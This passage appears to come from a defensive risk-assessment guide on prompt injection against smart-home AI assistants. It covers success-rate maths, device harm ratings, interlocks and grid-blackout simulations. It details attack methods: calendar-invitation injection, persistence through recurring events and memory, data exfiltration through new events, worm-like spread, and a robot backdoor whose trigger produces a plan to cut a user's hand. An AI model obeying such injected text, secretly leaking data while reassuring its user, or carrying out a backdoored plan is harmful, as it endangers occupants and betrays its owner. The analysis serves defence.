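If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts, about 63% in a hundred, and 95% in three hundred. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* accordingly described a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

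Independence is a strong assumption, and measured results depart from it. The table compares the formula's predictions with results on Gray Swan's tests. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
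| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overshoots because some situations are much easier to attack than others. The screen-operation test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. The attacker's overall success rate was 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, but all of them occurred in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If every scenario had carried the same 0.54% risk, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14.

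In a home, repeating the same invitation may therefore add little. An owner who asks about the week twice a day for seven days gives one event title 14 chances to work. The true chance of success is likely to be lower than the formula's 13%, because a model that ignored the title on Monday will probably ignore the same words on Tuesday.

The formula instead gives too low an answer if the attacker learns from failure and improves each invitation, because the success rate then rises with every attempt. Learning requires feedback, which a stranger outside the house seldom gets. A former partner who can see the window from the street gets some, and anyone can get plenty by practising on their own copy of the assistant.

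### One message sent to 10,000 homes

If assistants obeyed an injected instruction 1% of the time, a message read by 10,000 of them would open 100 windows on average. If each assistant responded independently, the total would nearly always fall between 80 and 120. The danger to each owner is small, but the manufacturer can be almost certain that some customers' windows will open.

However, the homes are not independent if they all run the same model and receive the same text. Suppose one wording in a hundred works in every home and the rest work in none. The average is still 100 windows per message, but one message in a hundred would open all 10,000 and the others would open none. An attacker could look for that wording on a test account and send only that, which would make the 1% average irrelevant. Real homes fall between full independence and identical behavior, because their calendars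 and conversations differ and a model does not always respond to the same text in the same way. The contest strategies that worked across many scenarios and several developers' models suggest that a shared weakness is a realistic concern.

Some injected messages never reach the model. If an attacker sends an invitation to 10,000 calendars, 4,000 accept it, and half of those owners ask about the week of the event, 2,000 assistants read it. If 1% of those assistants obey, 20 windows open. These shares are invented, but an assessor needs some estimate of them because most laboratory tests start with the attack already in the model's input. Mass mailing also gives the provider more chances to notice the message and block it everywhere.

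### Attempts and harm outside tests

A success rate is the share of attempted attacks that work. To estimate how many homes will be successfully attacked, an assessor would also need to know how often people attempt attacks, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

Observations from outside the laboratory have to be sorted by what they prove. Hidden instructions on a live web page are evidence of an attempt, but they do not show that any assistant read the page or obeyed them. To confirm harm, an investigator needs a record that connects the outsider's text to a tool call and the tool call to a result that hurt someone. The Gemini study is not evidence of a real-world attempt or of real-world harm, because the researchers attacked their own appliances.

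A lack of complaints from owners is poor evidence that nobody is attempting prompt injection, because few would connect an open window with instructions hidden in an old calendar event. An assessor should not lower a severity rating on that basis.

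## Authority over devices and the harm it allows

Once a model has obeyed an injected instruction, the damage depends partly on which device receives the command. A stranger who can switch on a lamp can cause a nuisance, while one who can unlock the front door can let a burglar in. The damage also depends on who is at home, what is near the device (curtains next to a heater, for example), and how long the device stays in the wrong state before anyone notices.

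### The devices in the example household

| Device | Direct effect | Harm that can follow | How easily it is undone | How soon someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Light goes on or off | Annoyance, lost sleep, a fall on dark stairs | One press of a switch | At once if someone is in the room |
| Heater | Room warms up or goes cold | Electricity cost, heat illness, burns, fire | Switching it off takes seconds, but injuries and fire damage remain | Within minutes or hours at home, days if the owner is away |
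| Window | Opens or closes | Burglary, spying, rain damage, trapped fingers | Closing it takes seconds, but stolen goods may never come back | Quickly at home, on return if the owner is away |
| Door lock | Unlocks or locks | Burglary, assault, someone shut out | Relocking takes seconds, but the intruder may already be inside | Possibly never, because an unlocked door looks like a locked one |

Most of these entries are judgments about ordinary homes. Nassi and colleagues made similar judgments about the lights, boiler and window in their Gemini study. They expect that an absent owner could take hours or days to notice that a boiler or light was on, but still count the financial loss as minor. That is consistent with the cost of running a 1.5-kilowatt heater for a 48-hour weekend, which is about $22 for 72 kilowatt-hours at 30 cents each. They consider an open window much more serious, because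 a burglar could climb through it and a stranger could photograph the occupant.

They also describe all three actions as easy to reverse. The devices can easily be set back, but an assessor should record separately whether anyone can repair the harm. Early detection matters more for a heater than for a lock. A heater does more damage the longer it runs, so an owner who notices early prevents most of it. An intruder at the door needs the lock open for only a few seconds, and an alert an hour later helps only the police. A lock that requires a PIN before it opens would deserve a lower rating.

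A command and its opposite can both do harm. Switching the heater off in winter could freeze the pipes or endanger a frail occupant, and locking the door could shut a child outside. An assessor who considers only "heater on" and "door unlocked" will miss these cases.

### Cameras, ovens, alarms and vehicles

An attacker who controls a camera can watch the household or stop the recording. Nobody can take back images once they have left the home, and the only sign that someone is watching may be a small indicator light. Nassi and colleagues place live recording of a user among the most serious privacy harms. If the attacker stops the recording, the owner may find out only when looking for footage of a burglary.

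An oven draws about 4,000 watts, according to *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), which bases its figures on a manufacturer's appliances. Heating an oven wastes electricity if it is empty and can start a fire if somebody stores plastic containers in it. Someone at home would probably smell the fire within minutes, but if nobody is home, the first person to notice might be a neighbour who sees smoke.

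Disarming a burglar alarm does no harm until an intruder enters and nothing sounds, so an assessor should rate the alarm together with the lock and the window. A false alarm is easy to notice and silence, but a household that hears several may start to ignore them.

A connected car's severity rating depends on which functions the maker offers to assistants. Unlocking the car exposes it to theft, and the owner may not notice until morning. Starting a petrol engine in a closed garage attached to the house could fill the bedrooms with carbon monoxide, which has no smell and can kill people in their sleep. Nassi and colleagues' example of a life-threatening outcome is a car hijacked while its owner is driving. An assistant that can only unlock and preheat the car cannot cause that, so the assessor should not assume that outcome for every car.

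### Robots

A robot acts directly by moving, so the harm it can do depends on what it can reach, lift and hold. A hijacked vacuum cleaner may knock over a vase, but a kitchen robot holding a knife could permanently injure someone. A person beside the robot would notice at once but might not have time to step away. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that any channel supplying data to the model could carry an attack, including microphones and the laser sensors robots use to measure distance.

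Researchers at Northern Arizona University and Tallinn University of Technology tested prompt injection on robots in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026). They inserted instructions directly into the robots' tasks and indirectly through the software that interprets the robots' surroundings. Both single robots and teams took actions the attacker wanted and completed fewer of their assigned tasks. In teams, the injection could also spread from one agent to another.

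*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a better-publicised study from Binghamton University, describes a different attack, in which an attacker trains a backdoor into part of the robot's planning system. This can be mistaken for prompt injection because *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, November 2026), which reported on the study, said that attackers could "inject" trigger words into AI models.

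The robots in that study send their requests to a large model on a central server. Each robot also has a small set of parameters, tuned for its own job, that steers the central model's answers. The attacker either supplies poisoned examples for the tuning or gains access to the tuning process. The attack doesn't change the central model, and the robot makes coffee as usual until a request contains the trigger word. Then it follows a harmful plan that the attacker chose during training.

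In every trial in a simulated household, one trigger produced a plan to cut the user's hand. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on a physical robot in a laboratory. According to Van Wonderen, the robot cut a model hand when they asked it to cut an apple.

The Binghamton result is good evidence that a bad plan can cause physical injury, but its 100% success rate should not be used in a prompt injection rating. A stranger could perhaps send the trigger word in a message, but it would work only on a robot whose parameters someone had already poisoned. Manufacturers need to check where their parameters and training data came from, which is a separate task from protecting a clean model against a malicious calendar invitation.

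Attackers can also do harm by keeping a robot still. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on defending robots, cites earlier work in which false but plausible warnings could keep a robot stopped or distracted. Stopping is usually the safest response for a robot with a knife, but it could be dangerous when the robot's job is to bring an immobile person their medicine.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

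Safety engineers have long had to rate faults whose effects depend on the circumstances. Engineers who apply ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, answer three questions about each hazard.

- **Severity** describes the injuries, from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening with uncertain survival, or fatal). Unlike the severity of a software flaw, it leaves out ease of attack.
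- **Exposure** describes how often people are in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 (almost inconceivable) to E4 (common). Brake failure matters more on a motorway than in a parking space, for instance.
- **Controllability** describes whether the driver or others involved could avoid the harm, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). In C1, at least 99% of people could avoid it.

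Together, the three classes determine how rigorously engineers must guard against the hazard, from level A to level D, the strictest. If none of the classes is zero, the standard's table matches the sum of the three numbers: a total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, covers safety-related electronic systems in many industries. Its guidance includes four consequence categories. Engineers usually read "catastrophic" as several deaths, "critical" as one death, "marginal" as major injury to one or more people, and "negligible" as minor injury at worst. CVSS uses these categories in its safety metrics.

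The categories are useful for homes because an assessor has to name the injury to use them. "Heater switched on" could belong to any category, depending on the harm that follows. A slight burn would be negligible, and a disabling burn would be marginal. The death of an occupant would be critical, and a fire that killed several people in a block of flats would be catastrophic. The categories leave out how likely each outcome is and whether the victim could have prevented it. Exposure and controllability partly cover these factors.

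### One heater in three homes

Suppose an injected instruction turns the example household's heater to full power on a hot night, and it runs until the room is dangerously hot. The table applies the ISO 26262 classes to three versions of that home. The ratings are illustrative because the standard covers malfunctions in cars, not heaters or attackers.

| Who is at home | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
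|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult who is awake | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| Nobody | S0 | Not needed | Not needed | None |
| Someone alone who cannot leave their bed | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

The healthy adult and the person in bed face the same heat, which could kill either of them if it lasted long enough. The healthy adult can turn the heater off, unplug it or leave the room, but the person in bed can do none of these and cannot use a phone app either. A baby, a person with advanced dementia or a heavily sedated patient would be in the same position. If the healthy adult is asleep, the assessor should choose C2 or C3, depending on whether the heat would wake them in time.

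The Gemini study's ratings are too coarse here. Nassi and colleagues give the boiler and the lights the same safety rating, which is reasonable for a healthy adult in an ordinary room. But in the third home, the heater belongs near the top of any scale and the lamp near the bottom.

The empty home gets no level because ISO 26262 covers only harm to people. The owner could still lose the building, so a household rating needs a separate entry for property. A home must also count as empty only when nobody is within reach of the fault. If the heater sets fire to a flat while its owner is away, the family sleeping upstairs is in danger, and the case is closer to the third row than the second.

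Exposure needs the most care when an attacker causes the fault. A random failure would probably happen on a day when a hot room does no harm, but an attacker can wait for a heatwave, and one who has learned the owner's routine can also choose the hour. The table therefore uses E4 even though dangerously hot nights may be rare. An assessor should reduce the exposure class only if the attacker has no control over the timing.

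### Interlocks that software cannot override

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents a machine from entering a dangerous state. Many electric heaters have a thermal cut-off, a heat-sensitive switch or fuse on the wire that feeds the heating element. If the heater gets too hot, perhaps because a towel has fallen on it, the cut-off breaks the circuit, and any further "heater on" commands from the assistant have no effect.

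A working safety cut-off on a device lowers the impact of an attack even if the attacker controls the model completely. Under David C's worst-case rule, an attacker with direct access to a heater that has one can still run up the electricity bill but is much less likely to start a fire. An assessor can count this reduction without estimating how often the model follows injected instructions, which is very useful because attack success rates are so uncertain.

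Cut-offs can fail, though. IEC 61508 grades protective functions by how often they fail when needed. For equipment that rarely has to act, the lowest grade covers failure rates between one in ten and one in a hundred. Suppose an attack switches on heaters in 100 homes, and five of the heaters are covered or pressed against a curtain and would each start a fire without a cut-off. If each cut-off independently fails one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one fire is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a cheap component can make a near-certain fire unlikely.

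The cut-off responds only to the heater's own temperature, so a heater operating normally can still make a small room too hot for someone who cannot leave. Protecting that person requires a separate limit on room temperature. Some cut-offs also reset themselves as they cool, so a heater that is still receiving the "on" command will start again.

An interlock must also be independent of the software the attacker can influence. A maximum temperature set in the heater's app does not count if the assistant can change it through the same account. A limit in the heater's own firmware is better if no remote command can change it. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes an attack on a cleaning robot in which the attacker intercepts the model's command on the network and substitutes an order to continue cleaning. The robot then does the opposite of what the model correctly decided, so a check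 inside the model would not help, but an obstacle sensor wired to stop the motors could.

Other devices have equivalent safeguards. A metal stop can prevent a window from opening wide enough to climb through, and a smoke alarm can sound without network approval. A door lock is harder to protect this way. A simple switch can detect overheating because it differs physically from normal heating, but a lock moves the same way for a burglar as for the owner. The lock therefore needs a check on who is making the request, or a second bolt that only someone inside can move by hand.

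### Guidance from industry

Operators of factories and power stations face a similar problem on a larger scale. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies list prompt injection among the risks and warn that attackers could manipulate AI systems into bypassing safety measures. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

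The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. They also want operators to define safe limits for each device and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Finally, they recommend sending data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network, which can let an AI read a temperature without being able to turn up the heat.

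The guidance addresses critical infrastructure and does not report tests of these measures. But its definition of operational technology includes building management systems and mechanisms that control physical access, which serve much the same purposes as a home thermostat and door lock. The advice on fallback is easy to apply in a home, where a heater should keep its own thermostat and a switch that works without the assistant. Human supervision is harder to provide there. The agencies caution that problems can escalate before operators notice them, even in workplaces with trained staff and monitoring screens, whereas a homeowner has neither and may be asleep.

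### Harm across many homes

A single message can reach thousands of assistants, but some harms grow with the number of homes much more than others. An attacker who unlocks 100 doors in 100 towns can enter only one home at a time, while 100 heaters can each start a fire without the attacker present. A manufacturer should therefore worry more about heaters, ovens and other devices that can do damage unattended than it would based on the rating for a single home.

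Switching many appliances at once could also affect people who own none of them. Soltan and colleagues simulated an attacker who had already taken control of many high-power devices on the same electricity grid. Suddenly switching them on makes demand exceed supply, which slows the generators and lowers the grid's frequency. If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators. A smaller increase in demand may leave the frequency stable but overload a transmission line. When that line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may also overload.

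The researchers assumed that an air conditioner uses 1 kilowatt, a space heater 1.5 and a water heater 5. The table gives their main blackout results. The number of devices for the 2004 grid was calculated from these wattages.

| Simulated grid | Change in demand | Devices needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model of the western North American grid | 30% increase | 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters | All generators disconnect |
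| Poland, summer peak 2008 | 1% increase | 210,000 air conditioners | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
| Poland, summer peak 2008 | About 80 megawatts of increases and decreases, with little change in the total | 80,000 air conditioners | 77 lines fail, 85% of demand loses power |
| Poland, summer peak 2004 | 1% increase | About 180,000 air conditioners | One line fails, no outage |
| Poland, summer peak 2004 | 10% increase | About 1.8 million air conditioners | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand loses power |

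A 1% increase in demand was disastrous in the 2008 model of the Polish grid but almost harmless in the 2004 model, partly because more lines in the 2008 grid were already heavily loaded. This difference is as important as the size of the blackouts, because an attacker who did not know the state of the grid could not predict the result. Soltan and colleagues point out, however, that the attacker could keep trying.

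They also acknowledge that their cascading failures may be the worst case, because they did not fully model how operators contain a failure. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added such protections to a simulation of a large North American grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) summarises the earlier research as showing that existing protections prevent large-scale consequences, but argues that an attacker with extra knowledge of the grid could mount more sophisticated attacks. An official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely, though possibly more likely in future, according to a 2019 government report cited by Route Fifty (2019), a news site for state and local officials.

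None of these simulations involved prompt injection. Soltan and colleagues name home assistants such as Amazon Echo and Google Home as a possible way to reach appliances, but they assume the attacker already controls the devices. Extending their results to language-model assistants is therefore an inference. A rough calculation suggests how demanding the attack would be.

The 1% increase in the 2008 Polish model amounts to 210 megawatts, or the draw of 140,000 space heaters. In the earlier mass-mailing example, 10,000 invitations led to 20 successful attacks. At that rate, turning on that many heaters would take 70 million invitations, about five for every household in Poland, even if every home had a connected heater that was switched off. If an attacker found wording that worked on every assistant that read it, 700,000 invitations would be enough.

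Timing is another obstacle. In the Gemini attacks, the device acted when the owner replied to the assistant, and thousands of owners would reply at different times of day. Disturbing the grid's frequency requires appliances to switch within seconds of one another. Overloading lines allows looser timing, but operators start adjusting generators within minutes, so a rise in load spread over a day would resemble ordinary demand. An assistant that can schedule device actions would weaken this protection, because devices in many homes could then switch at the same moment.

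The possibility of a blackout should therefore count in the risk assessment of a manufacturer that controls hundreds of thousands of heaters on one grid, not in the severity rating of one owner's heater. The manufacturer could reduce the risk by adding a random delay of a few minutes to remote commands for high-power appliances. Few owners waiting for a room to warm up would notice the delay.

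## Calendar write access and third-party connections

Write access to a calendar could let an attacker do more than disrupt meetings, even if it looks less serious than permission to unlock a door. Nassi and colleagues rated the impact of deleting or adding events as minor because the owner can easily reschedule a meeting. That is reasonable for a single lost meeting, but text written to a calendar stays there, other people may be able to read it, and a new event can send invitations to anyone. An attacker could exploit all three properties, though researchers have demonstrated only some of these attacks.

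### Changing the owner's plans

Nassi and colleagues made Gemini delete and add calendar events. The instruction arrived in an invitation's title, as in the window attack, and almost any reply from the user then led Gemini to delete a random event. This attack didn't need a second agent, because the calendar agent already had the tools to create and delete events.

The researchers tested only the changes to the calendar, but those changes could cause harm beyond it. A burglar could add a dinner across town to get the owner out of the house. Someone who relies on the calendar to take medicine could miss a dose if an attacker deleted the reminder. The owner can restore a deleted event only after noticing that it is gone, and they may not notice because the gap looks like free time.

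Some homes also let the calendar control devices, for example by switching off the heating whenever the calendar shows a holiday. An attacker who adds a false holiday in January can then turn off the heating without the assistant starting the home agent, so a confirmation step on the heater's tool call would not help. Before rating write access as minor, an assessor should find out what other software reads the calendar.

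### Storing text for the assistant to read later

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a review of multi-step attacks on language-model products, use the term "retrieval-dependent persistence" for malicious text that waits in a calendar or inbox until the assistant reads it again. With write access, an attacker could make the text much harder to remove:

1. The assistant reads a stranger's invitation and follows its instruction to create a second event, which repeats every Monday and contains another instruction.
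2. The owner finds the original invitation, deletes it and blocks the sender.
3. The following Monday, the owner asks about the day's events, and the assistant reads the second one.

The second event, created by the assistant, would name the owner as its organiser, so a filter that checks only strangers' invitations would miss it. Researchers have shown that Gemini obeys instructions in calendar events and that an attacker can choose what Gemini writes in new ones. No published attack on Gemini has combined the two, but the combination is plausible enough that an owner recovering from an attack should look for events the assistant created as well as the original invitation.

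### Leaking private data through a new event

An attacker can also use a calendar event to extract data. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported on 19 January that the security company Miggo had demonstrated this against Gemini.

The attacker sent an invitation with an instruction in its description. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary in a new event's description. It then gave the user a harmless answer, such as that the time slot was free, according to Android Authority.

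Accounts differ on who could read the new event. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says that the attacker could. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a narrower statement from Miggo, that the attacker could see it "in many enterprise calendar configurations". In a home, a stranger would probably not see a new event on a private calendar, but a former partner who still shares the family calendar would. An attacker might also get around the sharing settings by telling the assistant to add them as a guest, although the reports do not say that Miggo tried this.

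SecurityWeek reported that Google confirmed and fixed the flaw. The injected instruction read like an ordinary user request, so Miggo argued that filters for suspicious patterns are inadequate. Neither account mentions Gemini asking for approval before it created the event. This suggests that Google did not treat writing to a calendar as risky, the way it now treats controlling a device.

A similar flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records that the flaw exposed data from Gmail, Calendar and Docs before Google patched it. According to Brodt and colleagues, an attacker only had to share a document or a calendar invitation to exploit it.

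Calendars are one of many places where an assistant can leave stolen data. The Hacker News quotes a warning from the security company Praetorian that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to may become a way to leak data. In the example household, the assistant could put the owner's travel dates in a message or pass them to the outside device service.

### Sending invitations to other people

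An attacker could also make the assistant create an event with the malicious text in its title and invite the owner's contacts. If the contacts' assistants followed the text, they would invite more people. Nassi and colleagues proposed an email worm of this kind but did not test it, and no calendar version appears among the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues reviewed. Their review does include Morris II, a 2024 demonstration in which email assistants copied the malicious text into outgoing messages, and ZombieAgent, a 2026 attack that could copy itself and stay in ChatGPT's long-term memory.

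Calendar invitations would help the attacker because they would come from a friend's account, and a calendar set to accept events only from known senders would add them automatically.

The attack keeps spreading if each compromised home leads, on average, to more than one new compromised home. Suppose the compromised assistant invites 200 contacts, 70% of their calendars add the event, half of those owners ask their assistants about that week, and the injection succeeds in 1% of those cases. Each compromised home then leads to an average of 200 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.7 new ones, so the attack dies out after reaching about 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3, homes including the first. With the 3.1% success rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, the average rises to about 2.2, and the attack keeps growing until few new contacts remain.

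The other numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every contact has an assistant that can send invitations. But it shows that a modest difference in how often models follow injected instructions can determine whether an attack reaches a handful of homes or spreads widely. Limiting invitations could matter as much. If the assistant could invite no more than 20 people without approval, the higher average would fall from 2.2 to about 0.2.

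### How one agent's output starts another

An owner could prevent all four uses by making the calendar agent read-only, but an attacker could still open the window. In the Gemini attack, the calendar agent only had to pass an event's title to the orchestrator, which then started the home agent.

Some assistants guard against this by fixing their plan from the user's request before they read any outside text, so an injected instruction cannot add a step. Brodt and colleagues explain that attackers get around this defence by delaying the instruction until the user's next message starts a new plan. In the Gemini attacks, the instruction took effect when the user said "thanks".

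The permissions of the agent that reads an invitation are therefore a poor guide to the harm the invitation can cause. An assessor should list every tool that the orchestrator can reach, including tools in other apps. On Android phones, Gemini's utilities agent can open apps and web addresses. Nassi and colleagues used it to stream a user's video through Zoom, which already had permission to use the camera. They also used it to open a web address, which revealed the phone's IP address and let them estimate the user's location. Installing another app could therefore increase the harm an injection can do, even if the assistant stays the same.

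### Long-term memory and scheduled actions

Malicious text is more dangerous in long-term memory than in an old calendar event, because the assistant reads its memory in every conversation, whatever the owner asks. Each conversation gives the attacker another chance, but the model may still ignore the text, so Brodt and colleagues overstate the risk when they say the text is guaranteed to take effect again.

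Memory can also let an attacker change the goal later. In a 2024 demonstration called ZombAI, ChatGPT's memory held an instruction to keep fetching new commands from a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In a home, an attacker could plant such an instruction while the assistant controls only a lamp and use it months later, after the owner has connected a door lock. An assessor who adds a device to an existing assistant should therefore check its existing memory.

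An assistant's saved memories can also be a target. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack that made Gemini send the user's saved information and location to the attacker in a web request, without asking for confirmation. Google has since blocked this method.

Scheduled actions raise a different problem, because if an assistant can set a timer for a device, an injected instruction needs to work only once. On Monday the assistant might schedule the window to open at 3 a.m. on Saturday, and ordinary software would carry out the command without calling the model again. Deleting the invitation or ending the session would not cancel the timer. The 14 scenarios in the Gemini study do not include such an attack, so this is an inference from how timers work. The possibility is still a good reason to show owners a list of pending actions and let them cancel any they don't recognise.

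### Outside services and account permissions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. A company that runs a device service can offer its tools through an MCP server, which an owner can add to any compatible assistant. The connection gives the assistant new actions, but it also sends text from the service to the model. In the example household, the outside service might report that an air filter needs changing. If an attacker could alter that report, an instruction in it could lead the assistant to unlock the door, even though the service has no access to the lock.

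Simon Willison, the developer who coined "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. He points out that vendors usually fix a reported data leak by blocking the route the data took. They cannot do this for a combination that users have put together themselves. A single server can also be dangerous. GitHub's official MCP server could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes, so an assistant using it could follow an instruction in a comment and leak the code.

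Brodt and colleagues include two other cases that depended on MCP connections, though neither involved a home. In one, a malicious server stole users' conversations. In the other, a message from Slack or GitHub led Cursor, a programming assistant, to run an attacker's code.

Account permissions can create the same exposure without MCP. When an owner signs in to a service through the assistant, the service issues a credential that the assistant presents with every request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that a valid credential may allow access but does not establish which actions are authorised. The lock company's server receives a genuine request from the owner's account, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger's invitation prompted it.

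The account may also give access to more devices and homes than the owner realizes. If it includes a heater in the home of the owner's elderly parents, an invitation sent to the owner could affect them. An assessor should therefore check which devices and homes each account can reach. If a service offers read-only access or access to selected devices, choosing either option limits the damage regardless of how the model behaves.

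### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for injected text that behaves like malicious software. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security teams use to describe network intrusions. The household examples below are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Example in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | The assistant reads an invitation |
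| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or the developer told it to refuse | The assistant ignores a rule against unlocking the door |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what the attacker can reach | The assistant lists the connected devices |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | The assistant saves the instruction to memory |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | The assistant checks for the attacker's latest message each morning |
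| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, apps or people | The orchestrator starts the home agent |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The door unlocks |

An attack can skip or combine stages. The review covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and its table lists four or more stages for 22 of them. None of the three cases from 2023 had that many, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 through January 2026. The abstract gives the number with four or more stages as "at least twenty-one", and the introduction gives it as at least 15, which matches the last period alone. No attack had more than five stages. The Gemini calendar study was one of nine cases with five, and Nassi co-wrote both that study and the review.

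The trend holds within this collection, but the reviewers chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers. The counts are therefore better evidence of what attackers could do than of what criminals are doing.

Brodt and colleagues argue that a product exposed to only the first stage of the kill chain presents less risk than one that allows all seven. That is a sensible way to compare products, but the number of stages is a poor measure of an attack's severity. One three-stage attack in the review took $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent. In a home, opening a window is a normal request that the model has no reason to refuse, so an attack may need very few stages. The kill chain is more useful for finding places to interrupt an attack. For example, clearing the assistant's memory would remove a stored instruction but would not stop a calendar invitation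 that opens the window the first time the assistant reads it.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", an assistant is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then place an instruction in the content that gets the assistant to collect the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this attack.

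Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and covers actions as well as theft. It says that within one session, an assistant should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in the same session, Meta says the assistant should not operate autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the designers must provide another reliable check.

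The table shows the results of both tests for the example household. The first four rows each remove at most one permission, and the others each remove a whole category.

| What the owner removes | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Devices an outsider's text could still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Complete | All three properties, so needs supervision | All |
| Door lock | Complete | All three | Lamp, heater, window |
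| Calendar writing | Complete, through messages | All three | All |
| Message sending | Complete, through the outside service | All three | All |
| Every source of outsiders' text | Broken | Two, so passes | None |
| All private data | Broken | All three if any device counts as a sensitive system, otherwise two | All |
| Every way to send data out | Broken | All three, because devices still change state | All |
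| Every way to change or send anything | Broken | Two, so passes | None |

Removing a single permission does not change the result of either test, because the assistant can do most things in the household in several ways. For example, it can still send data through the outside service, even if the owner feels safer after stopping it from sending messages.

Willison designed the trifecta to test for data theft, so it reveals little about physical harm. A stranger who wants a window opened doesn't need any private data, or for the assistant to send anything back. An assistant can pass the test with every device still exposed, as two rows of the table show, so an assessor should not treat a pass as evidence that a home is safe.

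The Rule of Two does better because switching on a heater counts as a change of state. But it is hard to decide which devices are sensitive systems. Most people would include the door lock but might leave out the heater. An assistant that reads web pages and controls only a heater would then have just two of the rule's properties and pass, even if the heater is in the bedroom of someone who cannot leave their bed. The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, so it gives the same result for a lamp and a lock if the owner counts both as sensitive.

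Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels any combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong for a home. Meta warns that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, and that the rule does not replace giving an assistant as few permissions as possible. The simplest correction is to count any device that could injure someone as a sensitive system. An assistant that controls such a device and reads outsiders' text would then always need supervision.

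The rule applies to one session at a time, so it can also miss instructions in stored text. Meta describes a new session as having a fresh context, but an assistant may load its long-term memory into every session. An instruction saved on Monday could then influence a session on Tuesday that appears to have only two properties because the assistant reads nothing from outsiders during it. To apply the rule properly, an assessor has to count memories and calendar events as untrustworthy if the assistant wrote them after reading outside text.

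Meta allows an assistant to move from one pair of properties to another during a session if the change interrupts the attack. A home assistant could lose access to its devices as soon as it reads a stranger's invitation and regain it only in a new session with no stored text from outsiders. That would have stopped the Gemini window attack, which needed the calendar and the home agent in the same conversation. But an owner who had just asked about the week's events could not then tell the assistant to turn on the heater, so many manufacturers would probably prefer to ask for the owner's approval instead.

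## Confirmation steps and other barriers before a device acts

The example household starts with no confirmation step. Adding one lowers the severity rating only to the extent that the owner would notice the attacker's command and refuse it, which depends heavily on how the assistant asks for confirmation.

### What a confirmation step must do

The request for approval has to state the real action, such as "Open the bedroom window now?" If the assistant only asks "Shall I continue?", the owner will assume it means whatever they last asked for and won't know there is a different action to refuse.

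The confirmation request also has to reach someone entitled to approve the command. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, everyone in the home can use Gemini once the household switches its speakers to it. An optional setting keeps the speaker listening for a few seconds after each answer. A child or guest could therefore approve a command meant for the owner. Nobody may be available to answer at 3 a.m., so the system should treat silence as a refusal.

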